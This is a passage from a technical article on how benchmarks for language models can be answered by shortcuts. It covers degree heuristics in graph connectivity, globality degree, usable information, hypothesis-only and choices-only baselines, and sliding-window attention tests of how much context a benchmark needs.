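A much simpler rule does as well, getting about 82% right. It gives the answer "not connected" if no link leaves the starting point or none arrives at the destination, and "connected" otherwise. The rule uses only the degree of the two points (their number of links), without searching for a path. The trained model's errors fit this rule. It was right on all the connected pairs and about 60% of the others, and when it answered "not connected", one of the two points almost always lacked the necessary link.

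The model's accuracy fell to 50% on graphs made entirely of rings, where every point has one link in and one link out, because it answered "connected" every time. It did so even in the easiest version, where a connected pair was only two links apart.

*Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity* (Ye, Fu and colleagues, 2025) shows that such a failure need not come from a lack of capacity. The researchers' two-layer transformers were almost perfect on new random graphs, but on graphs of two separate ten-point chains they almost never got every pair of points right. The paper proves that a simplified transformer with *L* layers can handle paths of up to 3^*L* links, so two layers are enough for the nine links in each chain. The models failed because too many of the random graphs used in training contained paths beyond their capacity, and on those graphs the degree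 rule was the best they could learn. When the researchers removed such graphs from training, the models learned a procedure that follows paths.

### What transformers can learn

Abbe and colleagues conjecture that a transformer can learn a task efficiently from scratch if and only if the task's globality degree stays constant as inputs get longer. By learning they mean only weak learning, which is beating the trivial guess by a margin that may shrink as inputs grow, but no faster than a fixed power of their length.

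They prove the negative half for one variant of the ring question, where the graph is either one ring of 3*n* points or three rings of *n*. The theorem assumes a transformer of polynomial size, which grows no faster than a fixed power of the input length. The transformer starts from random weights, and each token can draw on the tokens both before and after it. Training adjusts the weights step by step to reduce the average error over all possible items, with limited numerical precision or added noise. Under these conditions, the model never learns to beat the trivial guess. The general claim "remains conjectural", according to *A Sharper Picture of Generalization in Transformers* (Lintilhac and Shaikh, 2026).

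The barrier concerns learning, since a deep enough transformer could represent a correct procedure. In experiments, a model with 10 million parameters (adjustable weights) failed to learn the original ring question at *n* = 7 or more within 100,000 training steps. When it was trained on a mixture of sizes from 2 to 7, the model began to get the largest ones right within 30,000 steps. This is consistent with the theory, because easy items lower the degree of the mixture.

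Most current language models fall outside the theorem because they are pretrained, usually process text from left to right, and can write out intermediate steps. Writing out steps can turn a global question into a deep series of local ones. For parity, a model can write down after each bit whether the number of 1s so far is odd, so each entry depends on two tokens, the previous entry and the next bit. For the ring question, it can start at one named point and write down each point it reaches, which lowers the degree to 3.

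Depth can also make a question difficult. Abbe and colleagues trained a model on written walks of six steps, and it failed on walks of 12. It succeeded when they changed the format to show it only the question and the latest step. *Reasoning Models Reason Well, Until They Don't* (2025) reports a similar limit in commercial reasoning models of that year, such as DeepSeek's R1. Even on graphs that form a simple chain with no branches, the models "quickly drop in performance for large depths".

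It is less clear when a model will discover useful steps without being shown them. Abbe and colleagues extend their theorem to a model that may write intermediate text but gets no training on what to write, and it still fails. In *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason*, Ran-Milo, Alexander and Mendel (2026) study a different graph task and a simplified one-layer transformer. They prove that rewarding only correct final answers can teach the model to move through a graph point by point if enough training items need few steps, but that learning is infeasible without such items. The two results are compatible because all ring items of a given size are equally hard, so there are no easier ones to learn from.

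A high globality degree rules out shortcuts based on a few words or on word counts. But showing that a benchmark has a high degree requires knowing the process that generates its questions, and nobody can write that process down for exam questions or novels.

### Usable information

Usable information is the information that a particular family of models can extract, and an evaluator can estimate it from a sample of items. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) introduced the idea with the example of encrypted messages. In standard information theory, an encrypted message carries as much information about the sender's plans as the plain text, because unlimited computation could decipher it. But a reader who can't break the code learns nothing about those plans from it.

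The measure uses prediction loss, −log₂ of the probability that a model gives to the correct answer. The loss is 0 bits if the model is certain and right, 1 bit at a probability of one half and 2 bits at one quarter. Let *H*(*Y*) be the lowest average loss that any model in the family can achieve without seeing the input, and *H*(*Y*|*X*) the lowest it can achieve with the input. The usable information is the difference:

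*I*(*X* → *Y*) = *H*(*Y*) − *H*(*Y*|*X*).

Ethayarajh, Choi and Swayamdipta (2021), in *Understanding Dataset Difficulty with V-Usable Information*, turn this into a test for datasets. They fine-tune one copy of a model on the items and another on the same answers with the inputs left blank, and compare the average losses on items that neither copy has seen. They also train another copy on only part of each item to measure what that part contributes.

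Here is an invented benchmark with four options per item, in which each position is equally likely to hold the correct answer:

| What the model sees | Average loss | Typical probability of the correct option (geometric mean) | Usable information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2.0 bits | 25% | – |
| The options only | 1.4 bits | 38% | 0.6 bits |
| The question and the options | 0.3 bits | 81% | 1.7 bits |

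The options alone supply 0.6 of the 1.7 bits, or about 35%. Adding the question lowers the loss by another 1.1 bits.

That 35% is not the share of items with a shortcut, because different shares can produce the same average loss. If the options give away the answer on 30% of items and reveal nothing on the rest, the average loss is 0.7 × 2 = 1.4 bits. If they narrow four options to two on 60% of items and reveal nothing on the rest, the average loss is also 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 2 = 1.4 bits. The expected accuracy from the options alone would be about 48% in the first case and 40% in the second.

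Ethayarajh and colleagues also calculate a value for each item by comparing the two models' losses on it. *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) notes that this value can be negative, which means the model would have done better to ignore the input. Some of the items with the lowest values had wrong labels.

SNLI is the natural language inference dataset in which Gardner and colleagues found many words that give away the label. Its full sentence pairs gave BERT an average of 1.06 to 1.31 bits of information, depending on the label. The hypothesis alone gave 0.55 to 0.59 bits, roughly half, while the premise alone gave almost none. Shuffling the words preserved more than 90% of the information, so BERT could evidently do well on SNLI without knowing who did what to whom.

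Such shares need careful interpretation because part of an item can in principle give a model more usable information than the whole. Cutting confusing text could make the rest easier to use, just as deciphering a message makes it easier to use without adding to its content. An evaluator should therefore measure what the question adds to the options by comparing the model's loss when given only the options with its loss when given both, as in the 1.1 bits above.

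The globality degree and usable information both describe a distribution of questions, because a single question has one fixed answer and so there is no uncertainty for its tokens to reduce. Even the score of a single item depends on the items around it. For example, Ethayarajh and colleagues would expect "That was great!" to score differently among restaurant reviews than among film reviews.

Usable information also depends on the models. It is defined by the best model in a family, but the estimate comes from the model that training finds. On a large ring question, the estimate could be close to zero even if some setting of the weights solves it. A larger family may also be able to use clues in the answer options that a smaller one can't, so a low estimate for a small model doesn't show that a benchmark is free of such clues for a large one.

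## Hiding part of the question

Suppose an evaluator takes the clinic question from the first section and deletes everything except its four options. A solver can no longer work out the schedule. If it still picks the option that mentions a break, either the wording helped or it was lucky. A partial-input test repeats this over a whole benchmark, where lucky guesses average out.

### How to run the test

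1. Choose a part of the item that should be necessary for the answer, such as the question, the passage or the premise.
2. Remove it from every item. An evaluator can leave a blank or insert the same part of another item, which keeps the input looking normal.
3. Have the model answer what remains. The prompt should tell it to guess, because a model that declines to answer loses points even if the options contain a clue.
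4. Compare the score with chance level and with the same model's score on the complete items.

Scores from benchmarks with different numbers of options are easier to compare after normalising them:

(*kA* − 1)/(*k* − 1),

where *A* is the accuracy and *k* the number of options. This is the first section's formula for guessing, solved for *p*. The result is 0 at chance level and 1 for a perfect score. An accuracy of 60% gives 0.20 with two options but 0.56 with ten.

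If some answers are more common than others, chance level is too low a baseline, because a model can beat it by always giving the most common answer. The accuracy of that strategy is the majority baseline, *B*. The normalised score is then (*A* − *B*)/(1 − *B*), which is the same as the chance-level formula when *B* = 1/*k*.

The number of items also affects how easily a score can be distinguished from guessing. On 100 items with four options each, random guessing averages 25% with a standard error of 4.3 percentage points, so a score of 30% could easily be luck. With 1,000 items the standard error falls to 1.4 points, and a score of 30% is unlikely to be luck.

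### Inference without the premise

The test became well known in 2018, when several groups independently applied it to natural language inference. A hypothesis has no correct label without a premise, since "The children are asleep" follows from some premises and contradicts others. *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (Gururangan, Swayamdipta et al., 2018) describes a simple classifier that looks only at words and word pairs and was trained on the SNLI hypotheses alone. It still labelled 67.0% of the test hypotheses correctly, while always choosing the most common label would have scored 34.3%.

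Some of the clues may have come from the instructions to the crowdworkers, which gave a sample premise about two dogs running through a field. The sample hypotheses were that there are animals outdoors (true), that some puppies are running to catch a stick (undecided) and that the pets are sitting on a couch (false). In the finished dataset, "animal" and "outdoors" are among the strongest signs of a true hypothesis, and statements of purpose like "to catch a stick" suggest an undecided one. Length is also a clue, since the median undecided hypothesis has nine tokens, while 60% of the true ones have seven or fewer.

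Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018), in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, ran the test on ten datasets and beat the majority baseline on six. These are their results for seven of the ten, with the normalised score added:

| Dataset | Where the hypotheses came from | Majority baseline | Hypothesis only | Normalised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPR | Templates filled from older annotations | 65.4% | 86.6% | 0.61 |
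| SNLI | Crowdworkers | 34.3% | 69.0% | 0.53 |
| MNLI | Crowdworkers | 35.5% | 55.5% | 0.31 |
| SciTail | School science questions | 60.0% | 66.6% | 0.16 |
| JOCI | Automatic generation | 57.3% | 62.6% | 0.13 |
| FN+ | Automatic paraphrases | 57.5% | 61.1% | 0.09 |
| ADD-1 | Premises with an adjective added or removed | 85.3% | 85.3% | 0 |

In the last row, the model scored 85.3% on ADD-1 because it had learned to give the more common label every time. The baseline matters here because the same score looks far above chance when compared with the 50% expected from guessing evenly between two labels.

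On SPR, the model without premises beat the best published result (80.6%) for models that had them. One SPR hypothesis is "The judge was aware of the dismissing", which most people would accept without reading the premise. Poliak and colleagues allow that using such world knowledge may be a legitimate part of understanding language, even if it isn't what the task is meant to test. They are more worried about regularities that exist only in the dataset. Accuracy alone doesn't show how much of the model's success comes from each.

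Replacing the crowdworkers with language models does not remove the problem. *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024) reports high hypothesis-only accuracy on three datasets written by language models. Classifiers trained on one model's hypotheses did much better on other models' hypotheses than on SNLI, which suggests that the models' writing has patterns in common.

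### Reading tests without the passage

Reading comprehension items have two parts to hide. Kaushik and Lipton (2018), in *How Much Reading Does Reading Comprehension Require?*, trained models on items with the wrong passage or the wrong question, so that only one of the two carried information:

| Dataset | Task | Complete item | Question only | Passage only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Children's Book Test | Fill in a missing name after 20 sentences of a story | 74.9% | 50.6% | 40.8% |
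| Who-did-What | Fill in a missing person's name, using a news article | 67.0% | 41.8% | 52.2% |
| CNN | Fill in a missing name in a news summary | 77.8% | 25.6% | 38.3% |
| SQuAD | Mark the answer to a question in a paragraph | 70.7% | 0.6% | 10.9% |

The Children's Book Test offers ten candidates per question, so 50.6% accuracy without the story is far above chance. CNN's questions were harder to answer without the article, apparently in part because CNN, unlike Who-did-What, replaces all names with codes. This prevents a model from using what it remembers about a politician, for example.

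Kaushik and Lipton call SQuAD unusually well designed, but the 0.6% also reflects how the model had to answer. Without the real paragraph, it had to mark the answer in a jumble of random words and answers to other questions. A model that can write its own answers might get many right from what it learned in training.

Kaushik and Lipton also report that a simpler model got 22.6% of the missing names in the Children's Book Test right with all 20 sentences and 22.8% with only the last one. The simpler model may have been unable to use the other 19 sentences, since the better model in the table reached 74.9% on the same task. The similar scores therefore don't establish that the questions are local. Kaushik and Lipton limit the claim to "some models".

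Exams for people have the same weakness. Raina, Liusie and Gales (2023), in *Analyzing Multiple-Choice Reading and Listening Comprehension Tests*, found that automated systems could use world knowledge to answer questions better than chance when given only part of the passage or none of it. They suggest that test writers use these scores to check how much a question measures comprehension rather than general knowledge.

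### Options without the question

Until about 2020, researchers usually ran partial-input tests by training a model on the shortened items. In *Artifacts or Abduction*, Balepur, Ravichander and Rudinger (2024) instead prompted four open models with a few worked examples and then the options of each item, without the question. The models beat the majority baseline in 11 of 12 combinations of model and benchmark. The highest score was 58.5%, by Meta's Llama 2 on HellaSwag, 33 percentage points above the baseline.

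The researchers then tested three explanations, one of which was that the models had memorized the questions. They showed the models each question with four identical copies of the correct answer, with four blank options, or with no options, and asked for the correct letter. Only a model that remembered the question could do well, but scores rarely rose above the baseline.

Another explanation was that individual options look right or wrong by themselves, as they might if options with "always" tend to be wrong. To test this, the researchers had the models judge each option separately as true or false. A model that accepted two options, including the correct one, earned half a point, the expected score from guessing between them. The models scored lower this way than when they saw all four options together, both on ARC, a set of school science questions, and on MMLU. They were therefore probably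 comparing the options, for example by looking for one that differs from the rest.

Finally, the models may have inferred the question from the options. The researchers asked each model to write a question that fitted the options and then answer it. On ARC and MMLU, the models scored about as well this way as on the ordinary choices-only test. The researchers also examined 43 ARC items where Llama 2 wrote an answerable question and picked the correct option. In 42% of these, its question had the same meaning as the original.

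T5, an older model with less pretraining, scored 72.1% on HellaSwag after training on the answer options alone, but stayed close to the baseline on ARC. People wrote HellaSwag's correct endings and a machine generated the wrong ones, and T5 apparently learned to tell them apart. Success on ARC seems to depend on knowledge the larger models already had from pretraining.

In *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, Balepur and colleagues repeated the choices-only test on 12 newer models, with and without a chain of thought. GPT-5 got 55.7% on ARC, or 0.41 after normalising. Reasoning significantly improved choices-only accuracy in 15 of 36 combinations of model and benchmark, compared with 25 of 36 when the models also saw the question.

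On the graduate-level benchmark SuperGPQA, some models answering without a chain of thought, including GPT-5 Mini, scored about as well when shown only the answer options as when shown the complete items. The gap between the two scores widened noticeably when these models could reason first. A comparison between partial and complete items is therefore informative only if it uses the same settings as the published score.

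The researchers also read 180 chains of thought from ARC. Some contained poor reasons, such as choosing 1.5 because it was the "messiest" number. More often the models recalled facts, ruled out false statements or guessed the question. When a model guessed a question and then picked the correct option, its question matched the original 83% of the time, against 9% when it picked a wrong one. Recovering the question may lead models to the answer, or they may spot the correct option by some other clue and then invent a question to suit it.

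### Odd option out or hidden question?

Balepur and colleagues built this distinction into *BenchMarker*, the audit of 12 benchmarks described earlier. In one item, the options are a soda can, styrofoam plates, motor oil and medicine. A model could choose the can because it is the only drink, or because it infers that the question is probably about recycling.

The audit flags a possible shortcut only where models choose the correct answer without working out what the question is. Three models (GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5) guess the question, and a majority vote settles disagreements. Another language model judges whether a guessed question means the same as the original. On a sample of 271 items, its judgments matched those of human annotators 82% of the time. Answering "no shortcut" every time would have matched 64% of the time.

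| Benchmark | Options per item | Solved from the options | Suspected shortcut |
|---|---|---|---|
| PIQA (everyday physics) | 2 | 88% | 20% |
| HellaSwag (commonsense) | 4 | 84% | 14% |
| TruthfulQA (misconceptions) | Varies | 83% | 6% |
| ARC (school science) | 4 | 55% | 6% |
| SocialIQA (social situations) | 3 | 52% | 23% |
| OpenBookQA (school science) | 4 | 51% | 21% |
| MMLU (exam subjects) | 4 | 49% | 9% |
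| SAT (school maths) | 4 | 38% | 21% |
| SuperGPQA (graduate subjects) | Up to 10 | 27% | 10% |
| AQuA (maths) | 5 | 22% | 20% |
| CommonsenseQA | 5 | 14% | 4% |
| QASC (school science) | 8 | 13% | 4% |

The third column should be compared with the second. PIQA's 88% is less striking given that guessing would get about half the items right, and the figures for AQuA and QASC are about what guessing would produce.

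AQuA also reveals a weakness in the method. Its options are mostly bare numbers, from which nobody could reconstruct a word problem. Almost every correct choice therefore counts as a shortcut, including the lucky ones, so the 20% may include few answers based on real clues. The method can also overcount shortcuts when a model picks the only true statement among the options. The model is then using knowledge that the item may well be meant to test, but its answer counts as a shortcut if it guesses the hidden question incorrectly.

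For TruthfulQA, the 6% may be too low. Its options are often full statements that make the question easy to guess, but a model that guesses it can still choose an answer by a pattern in the wording. In one such pattern, the correct answer is the option with the most in common with the others, rather than the odd one out. The audit found this pattern to be widespread in TruthfulQA and in no other benchmark. It arises when a writer makes distractors by changing one detail of the correct answer. For example, among "Paris in 1889", "Paris in 1925", "London in 1889" and "Rome in 1850", the first has the most in common with the others.

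The two columns of results also lead to different conclusions about the benchmarks. On the complete items, the audit's ten models averaged 81% on those where the options alone had been enough and 70% on the rest. On TruthfulQA, the figures were 83% and 50%. The models may use the same clues when they can see the question, or familiar facts may make an item easier in both conditions. The models had no such advantage on suspected shortcuts, as an earlier section reported.

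Repairing a benchmark does not necessarily remove its clues. GoldenSwag, a revision of HellaSwag by Chizhov and colleagues (2025), has fewer items with several correct endings (4% instead of 18%) and fewer with options of unequal length (43% instead of 52%). But the audit suspected shortcuts in 34% of its items, compared with 31% in HellaSwag. (That 31% matches the result with GPT-5 as the only guesser, which is higher than the majority vote's 14%.)

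### Medical exams without the pictures

Evaluators can run a rough choices-only test without a language model. García-Hidalgo (2026) studied 839 questions from Spain's January 2026 entrance exams for specialty training in medicine, nursing, psychology and pharmacy. Always choosing the longest of the four options got 34.6% right, or 0.13 on a scale where chance is 0 and a perfect score is 1. A classifier that used several surface features did no better, at 34.4%.

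The clue exists, but it cannot explain much of the top score of 94.8%. If the language models had relied on it, they should have done better on the questions where it works. An odds ratio above 1 would have pointed to this kind of reliance on surface features, but the estimated ratio was 0.87, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.72 to 1.04.

The study also included questions with images. Models had lower odds of answering these correctly than other questions, with an odds ratio of 0.33 when they received the image and 0.11 when they did not. For a model that gets 95% of the other questions right, these ratios correspond to about 86% accuracy with the image and 68% without it. The larger drop without the image suggests that the images supplied information the models needed, but the model in this example could still answer many of the questions from the text.

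### Success does not show that a model uses the clue

Success on any partial-input test shows that a shortcut is available, "not that models use it" (*Auditing Failure Attribution*, 2026).

Gururangan and colleagues divided the SNLI test set into easy items, which their classifier had labelled correctly without the premise, and hard items, which it had not. The best of three full models scored 93.4% on the easy items and 72.7% on the hard ones. They concluded that such models "rely heavily" on clues in the hypothesis. The gap supports some reliance, although hard items may also be harder for other reasons. But a model that made the same choices as the classifier would have got every hard item wrong, so the full models must also have been using something else, presumably the premise.

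Srikanth and Rudinger (2022) tested this more directly and gave their answer in their title, *Partial-Input Baselines Show That NLI Models Can Ignore Context, But They Don't*. As *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals* (2023) explains, they used counterfactuals, which are edited versions of the items. For example, the hypothesis "The man is asleep" is false given the premise "A man is repairing a bicycle". A model could guess this without reading the premise, because crowdworkers often wrote about sleeping to contradict a premise. If the premise is changed to "A man is snoring in a hammock", a model that ignores it will still answer "false", while one that reads it should change its answer.

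An evaluator can also move the clue and leave everything else unchanged. *Auditing Failure Attribution* does this to test models that search the record of an AI agent's work for the step where the agent went wrong. If the model's answer changes when the clue moves and the error stays in place, the clue must have caused the change.

Even without new items, an evaluator can learn more by comparing the model's answers item by item than by comparing the two total scores. Suppose a model gets 500 of 1,000 items right when it sees only the options and 700 right when it also sees the question. Adding the question may have corrected 200 wrong answers and made no right answers wrong. Or it may have corrected 400 and made 200 right answers wrong. The difference in accuracy is the same, but the second pattern is hard to reconcile with a model that keeps its guess and ignores the question.

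### Failure does not show that there is no clue

A clue may also be visible only when both parts of an item are present. *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines* (2019) demonstrates this with real and artificial data. In several of its examples from a natural language inference dataset, the hypothesis is that a child is crying. This is false when the premise mentions a camera and true when it does not. The hypothesis alone doesn't determine the label, but a model with both sentences could get these items right by checking for one word in each.

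SNLI has a natural clue of this type. Gururangan and colleagues found that 8.8% of true hypotheses consist entirely of words from the premise, compared with 0.2% of the others. Since the three labels are about equally common, a model that answers "true" whenever this happens will be right in about 96% of those cases. No hypothesis-only test can detect this clue, because finding the overlap requires both sentences. *Beyond Leaderboards* (2020), a survey of such methods, therefore warns against taking a near-chance score as proof that a dataset is free of clues.

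A hypothesis-only model may also be too weak to use the clues in the hypothesis. One of Poliak and colleagues' ten datasets, DPR, tests whether a model knows what a pronoun refers to. Its hypotheses repeat the premise with the pronoun filled in, as in "People raise dogs because dogs are afraid of thieves". Most readers can reject that sentence without seeing the premise. The hypothesis-only model, trained on at most 3,400 sentence pairs, scored 49.95%.

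## Limiting how far back the model can look

A partial-input test needs items with parts that an evaluator can name and remove, such as a premise or a question. For items without such parts, like a story with its last word missing, an evaluator can instead limit how many preceding tokens the model can use. If the score hardly falls under a very tight limit, the items may be answerable from nearby text alone.

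### How an attention window works

A transformer processes text in layers. Each token has a state, which is a list of numbers, and in every layer attention updates that state with information from earlier tokens. No other component moves information between tokens. In each layer, full attention can draw on all the preceding tokens, while sliding-window attention can draw only on the *W* most recent ones, counting the current token.

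Suppose each word is one token, *W* is four, and a model has to continue "The doctor takes a 10-minute break after every third". With a single layer, the model can use only "break after every third", which fits "lap" as well as "patient" because it leaves out "doctor".

Additional layers extend the reach. In the first layer, information about "doctor" can pass to "10-minute", three words later. In the second it can move on to "every", and in the third to "third", where the model makes its prediction. DeLise and Cromelin (2026), in *Thinking Outside the Box*, give the maximum distance for *L* layers as

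*L*(*W* − 1).

Three layers with a window of four can therefore reach back nine tokens, and "doctor" is only seven back. The formula gives the maximum reach, but a model may not pass the information along that far, and this affects how to read the results below.

### Twelve tests at six window sizes

Von Oswald, Scherrer and colleagues (2025), in *MesaNet*, introduced a new type of layer for language models and used transformers with limited windows as a yardstick for it. They trained models of about 400 million and 1 billion parameters from scratch on 15 or 50 billion tokens of text, which gives four settings. In each setting, they compared windows of 4, 16, 64, 256 and 1,024 tokens with full attention over 2,048 tokens. They then sorted common benchmarks by two conditions:

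1. The score rises as the window grows from 4 to 16 to 64.
2. No model with one of these three windows beats the model with full attention.

A benchmark counts as global if it meets both conditions and as local otherwise. Here "global" means only that a wider window helps. The answer need not combine many pieces of information, which is what the globality degree in an earlier section measures.

These are the results for the largest setting, 1 billion parameters and 50 billion tokens. The last column is the share of the above-chance score that a model with a window of four reaches, (*A*₄ − *c*)/(*A*_full − *c*), where *c* is chance level.

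| Test | Group | Chance | Window 4 | Window 64 | Full attention | Kept at window 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAMBADA (last word of a story passage) | Global | ≈0% | 24.6% | 46.1% | 48.9% | 50% |
| HellaSwag | Global | 25% | 44.9% | 51.3% | 53.6% | 70% |
| RACE-M (middle-school reading exams) | Global | 25% | 28.2% | 38.4% | 42.3% | 18% |
| RACE-H (high-school reading exams) | Global | 25% | 27.1% | 33.5% | 37.3% | 17% |
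| PIQA | Local | 50% | 70.4% | 71.9% | 72.3% | 91% |
| StoryCloze (choosing a story's ending) | Local | 50% | 68.6% | 71.7% | 72.3% | 83% |
| ARC-Easy | Local | 25% | 48.2% | 49.6% | 49.4% | 95% |
| SocialIQA (SIQA) | Local | 33% | 39.6% | 40.7% | 40.2% | 91% |
| OpenBookQA | Local | 25% | 32.8% | 33.4% | 35.2% | 76% |
| BoolQ (yes-or-no questions on a passage) | Local | 50% | 60.2% | 56.7% | 60.7% | 95% |
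| WinoGrande (what a pronoun refers to) | Local | 50% | 52.5% | 53.4% | 54.6% | 54% |
| ARC-Challenge | Local | 25% | 24.8% | 26.7% | 28.2% | None |

The global group's average rises from 31.2% with a window of four to 45.5% with full attention. The local group's average rises only from 49.6% to 51.6%. A window of 64 is enough for most of the global group's gain, bringing its average to 42.3%.

### Solved locally or too hard

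Von Oswald and colleagues mention two possible explanations for a flat row in the table. The items may test pattern matching among neighbouring words, or they may be so hard for these models that the scores are mostly noise.

PIQA fits the first explanation. The model with the smallest window gets 70% right where guessing would get 50%, and full attention adds only two points. ARC-Easy and StoryCloze look similar.

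WinoGrande and ARC-Challenge fit the second. Even with full attention, the model scores less than five points above chance on either, so a narrow window can't lower its score much. Each test has around 1,200 items, so each score has a standard error of about 1.3 or 1.4 points. WinoGrande's 54% in the last column means very little because it is the ratio of two small gains (2.5 and 4.6 points).

BoolQ is the most misleading row. As the window widens, its score goes from 60.2% to 53.4%, 56.7%, 58.4%, 62.2% and finally 60.7%. The lack of a trend is more likely because these models could not use the passage that comes with each question than because the passage is unnecessary. SocialIQA and OpenBookQA are harder to classify because their scores with full attention are about seven and ten points above chance. An evaluator should therefore check that the model scores well above chance with full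 attention before calling a benchmark local.

### How firm the grouping is

The two conditions do not quite reproduce the published groups. If only the largest setting counts, WinoGrande, ARC-Challenge and StoryCloze meet both conditions and should be global. Each fails in at least one smaller setting, which would explain their local label if a benchmark has to pass in every setting. But then RACE-M should be local too, because its score falls from 29.6% to 29.0% between windows 4 and 16 in the setting with 400 million parameters and 50 billion tokens.

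That dip is trivial. The spacing of the RACE-M scores implies a test of about 362 questions, so the dip amounts to two of them. The real weakness is that the conditions depend only on whether a score rises, not on how much. Elsewhere in the paper, von Oswald and colleagues describe the global group as the benchmarks with a significant gain and the local group as those with little gain. This description fits the table better than the formal conditions do.

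The comparison also slightly favours full attention. The researchers tuned the learning rate (the size of the training steps) for their main models but gave all the window models the same untuned rate. Poor tuning could make a benchmark look more dependent on distant text than it is, but it could not produce the window models' high scores on PIQA.

Results from Hawk, a recurrent network, support the broad division between the local and global groups. A recurrent network carries forward a fixed-size summary of the text instead of looking back at earlier tokens. Hawk predicted tokens near the start of a text better than the other models did, but fell behind further in. In the largest setting, Hawk and full attention both scored 51.6% on the local group, but on the global group Hawk scored 41.2% and full attention scored 45.5%.

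### Larger models

Von Oswald and colleagues expect the groups to change slightly with larger models or other training data. In *Sliding-window beats linear attention*, Jolicoeur-Martineau, Cameron and colleagues (2026) report results for models of up to 72 billion parameters, although they were studying how to save memory. They restricted trained models to 64 tokens without further training. These always included the first four tokens of the text, because trained models attend heavily to them and fail without them.

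Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters scored 81.6% on WinoGrande with full attention and 81.7% with a 64-token window. On ARC-Challenge it scored 61.4% and 61.2%. At this size the scores are far above chance, so noise no longer explains the lack of a difference. But a WinoGrande item is a sentence or two long and fits inside 64 tokens, so the window removed little or nothing. These results do not show whether a large model would still succeed with a window of four tokens.

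The MMLU score fell from 78.9% to 73.2%. Five worked examples came before each question, and the window cut off those examples along with the beginnings of longer questions. Either loss could explain the drop.

The effect on GSM8K was much larger. A Qwen2.5 model with 7 billion parameters fell from 75.6% to 0.0% with the 64-token window, and to 41.7% with 512 tokens. This drop doesn't show that the problems are global, because the question slides out of the window as the model writes out its working. A window test of questions that need written reasoning should therefore keep the whole question visible and limit only the rest of the context.

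### LAMBADA and the reach of stacked layers

LAMBADA is useful for checking the method because its makers tested how much of each passage people need to guess the last word. *The LAMBADA dataset* (Paperno, Kruszewski and colleagues, 2016) takes passages from unpublished novels and removes the last word. In one passage, a couple talk about a baby who "wasn't exactly planned for", and the man asks, "Do you honestly think that I would want you to have a ...?" The missing word is "miscarriage". Few of the words that fit the final sentence also fit the earlier conversation.

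They selected the passages in stages:

1. Four simple language models tried to predict the missing word. If any of them gave it a probability of at least 0.00175, the passage was out.
2. One person read the whole passage and had to guess the exact word.
3. A second person had to do the same.
4. Up to ten others saw only the final sentence and had three guesses each. The passage stayed in only if all of them failed.

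About one in 25 of the passages that reached the human stages survived, leaving 10,022 with an average length of about 75 tokens.

Because of this selection, a model that can see only the last four tokens should get almost nothing right. Yet the largest window-4 model of von Oswald and colleagues got 24.6%. By the formula for stacked layers, its 28 layers give it a maximum reach of 28 × 3 = 84 tokens, more than an average LAMBADA passage, which may explain the score. Window-4 models with 1 billion parameters got 8.5% after 15 billion tokens of training and 24.6% after 50 billion, as one would expect if they gradually learned to pass information along. They may also have learned patterns in the final words that people miss.

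DeLise and Cromelin tested such relaying directly. They placed a secret code in a text, followed it with filler, and had models choose the code from four candidates. When a model received only the last 512 tokens and the code lay just outside them, accuracy averaged 24.4%, which is chance. In the other condition, the model read the whole text in order but kept only the states of the 512 most recent tokens, which could contain traces of earlier text. With the code just outside those 512 tokens, Mistral 7B got 97% right and Muse Glimmer, a model from Meta, got 100%. Llama 3.1 8B got 82%, and two small Qwen models got 32% and 47%.

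Mistral and Muse Glimmer are also the two models whose designs include sliding windows. DeLise and Cromelin suggest that training with windows may teach a model to relay information, though two models are weak evidence. If so, the problem is worse for the MesaNet comparison, because its window models were trained with windows from the start.

Other work suggests that relayed information fades quickly. According to *Effective Distillation to Hybrid xLSTM Architectures* (2026), a model's reach in practice grows much more slowly than its number of layers and favours recent tokens. MIT HAN Lab's *Why Stacking Sliding Windows Can't See Very Far* argues that this reach stays close to a single window regardless of the number of layers, because information is diluted at each step. The secret codes do not contradict this, since they lay only a few tokens outside a window of 512. Relaying would be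 harder with a window of four, because information would need many relays to cross even one LAMBADA passage.

The 70% on PIQA does not prove that four neighbouring words are enough, because a reach of 84 tokens would cover most PIQA items completely. To rule out relaying, an evaluator can shorten the input itself, so that the model never processes the earlier words.

A question can also require the whole passage without requiring much reasoning. In more than 80% of LAMBADA passages, the missing word already appears earlier, and 48% of the missing words are names. Paperno and colleagues found that picking a random capitalised word from the passage was right 7.3% of the time, while none of the language models they tested in 2016 got more than 0.1%. A model can get some of the answers right by repeating a suitable name from the passage, which takes a wide window but very little reasoning.

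### Why HellaSwag counts as global

HellaSwag is in the global group, although Balepur and colleagues found that models could often choose the right ending without seeing the beginning. These results are compatible because a choices-only test hides the beginning but shows each ending in full, while a window of four also hides most of the ending. By the tenth word of an ending, the model can no longer directly see the first six.

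Evaluators usually score small models on HellaSwag by computing the probability the model assigns to each ending and counting the most probable one as its answer. Clues in the wording of an ending, such as an awkward turn halfway through, may extend over 10 or 20 tokens, so a wider window would help a model detect them even if it made no use of the beginning of the story.

By two measures from von Oswald and colleagues, HellaSwag belongs with the local group. The model with a window of four reaches 70% of the above-chance score on HellaSwag, compared with 18% on RACE-M. Hawk, which does badly on the rest of the global group, beats full attention on HellaSwag in all four settings (54.3% against 53.6% in the largest).

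Running the window models on the endings alone would help identify the source of the gain. If the score still rises by about six points between windows 4 and 64, the gain comes from the endings. If it stays flat, the models were using the beginning of the story.

### The shortest context that is enough

Instead of fixing a window and measuring accuracy, an evaluator can take a single correct prediction and find out how little text the model needed for it. Vakilian, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Short-Context Dominance*, call this amount the minimal context length. Let *s* be a text, *t* the token that comes next, and *s*[−*l*:] the last *l* tokens of *s*. Then

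MCL(*s*|*t*) = the smallest *l* for which Top₁(*s*[−*l*:]) = *t* and ΔConf(*s*[−*l*:]) ≥ *δ*.

Top₁ is the token to which the model assigns the highest probability, and ΔConf is the difference between that probability and the second-highest. The researchers set *δ* at 0.2.

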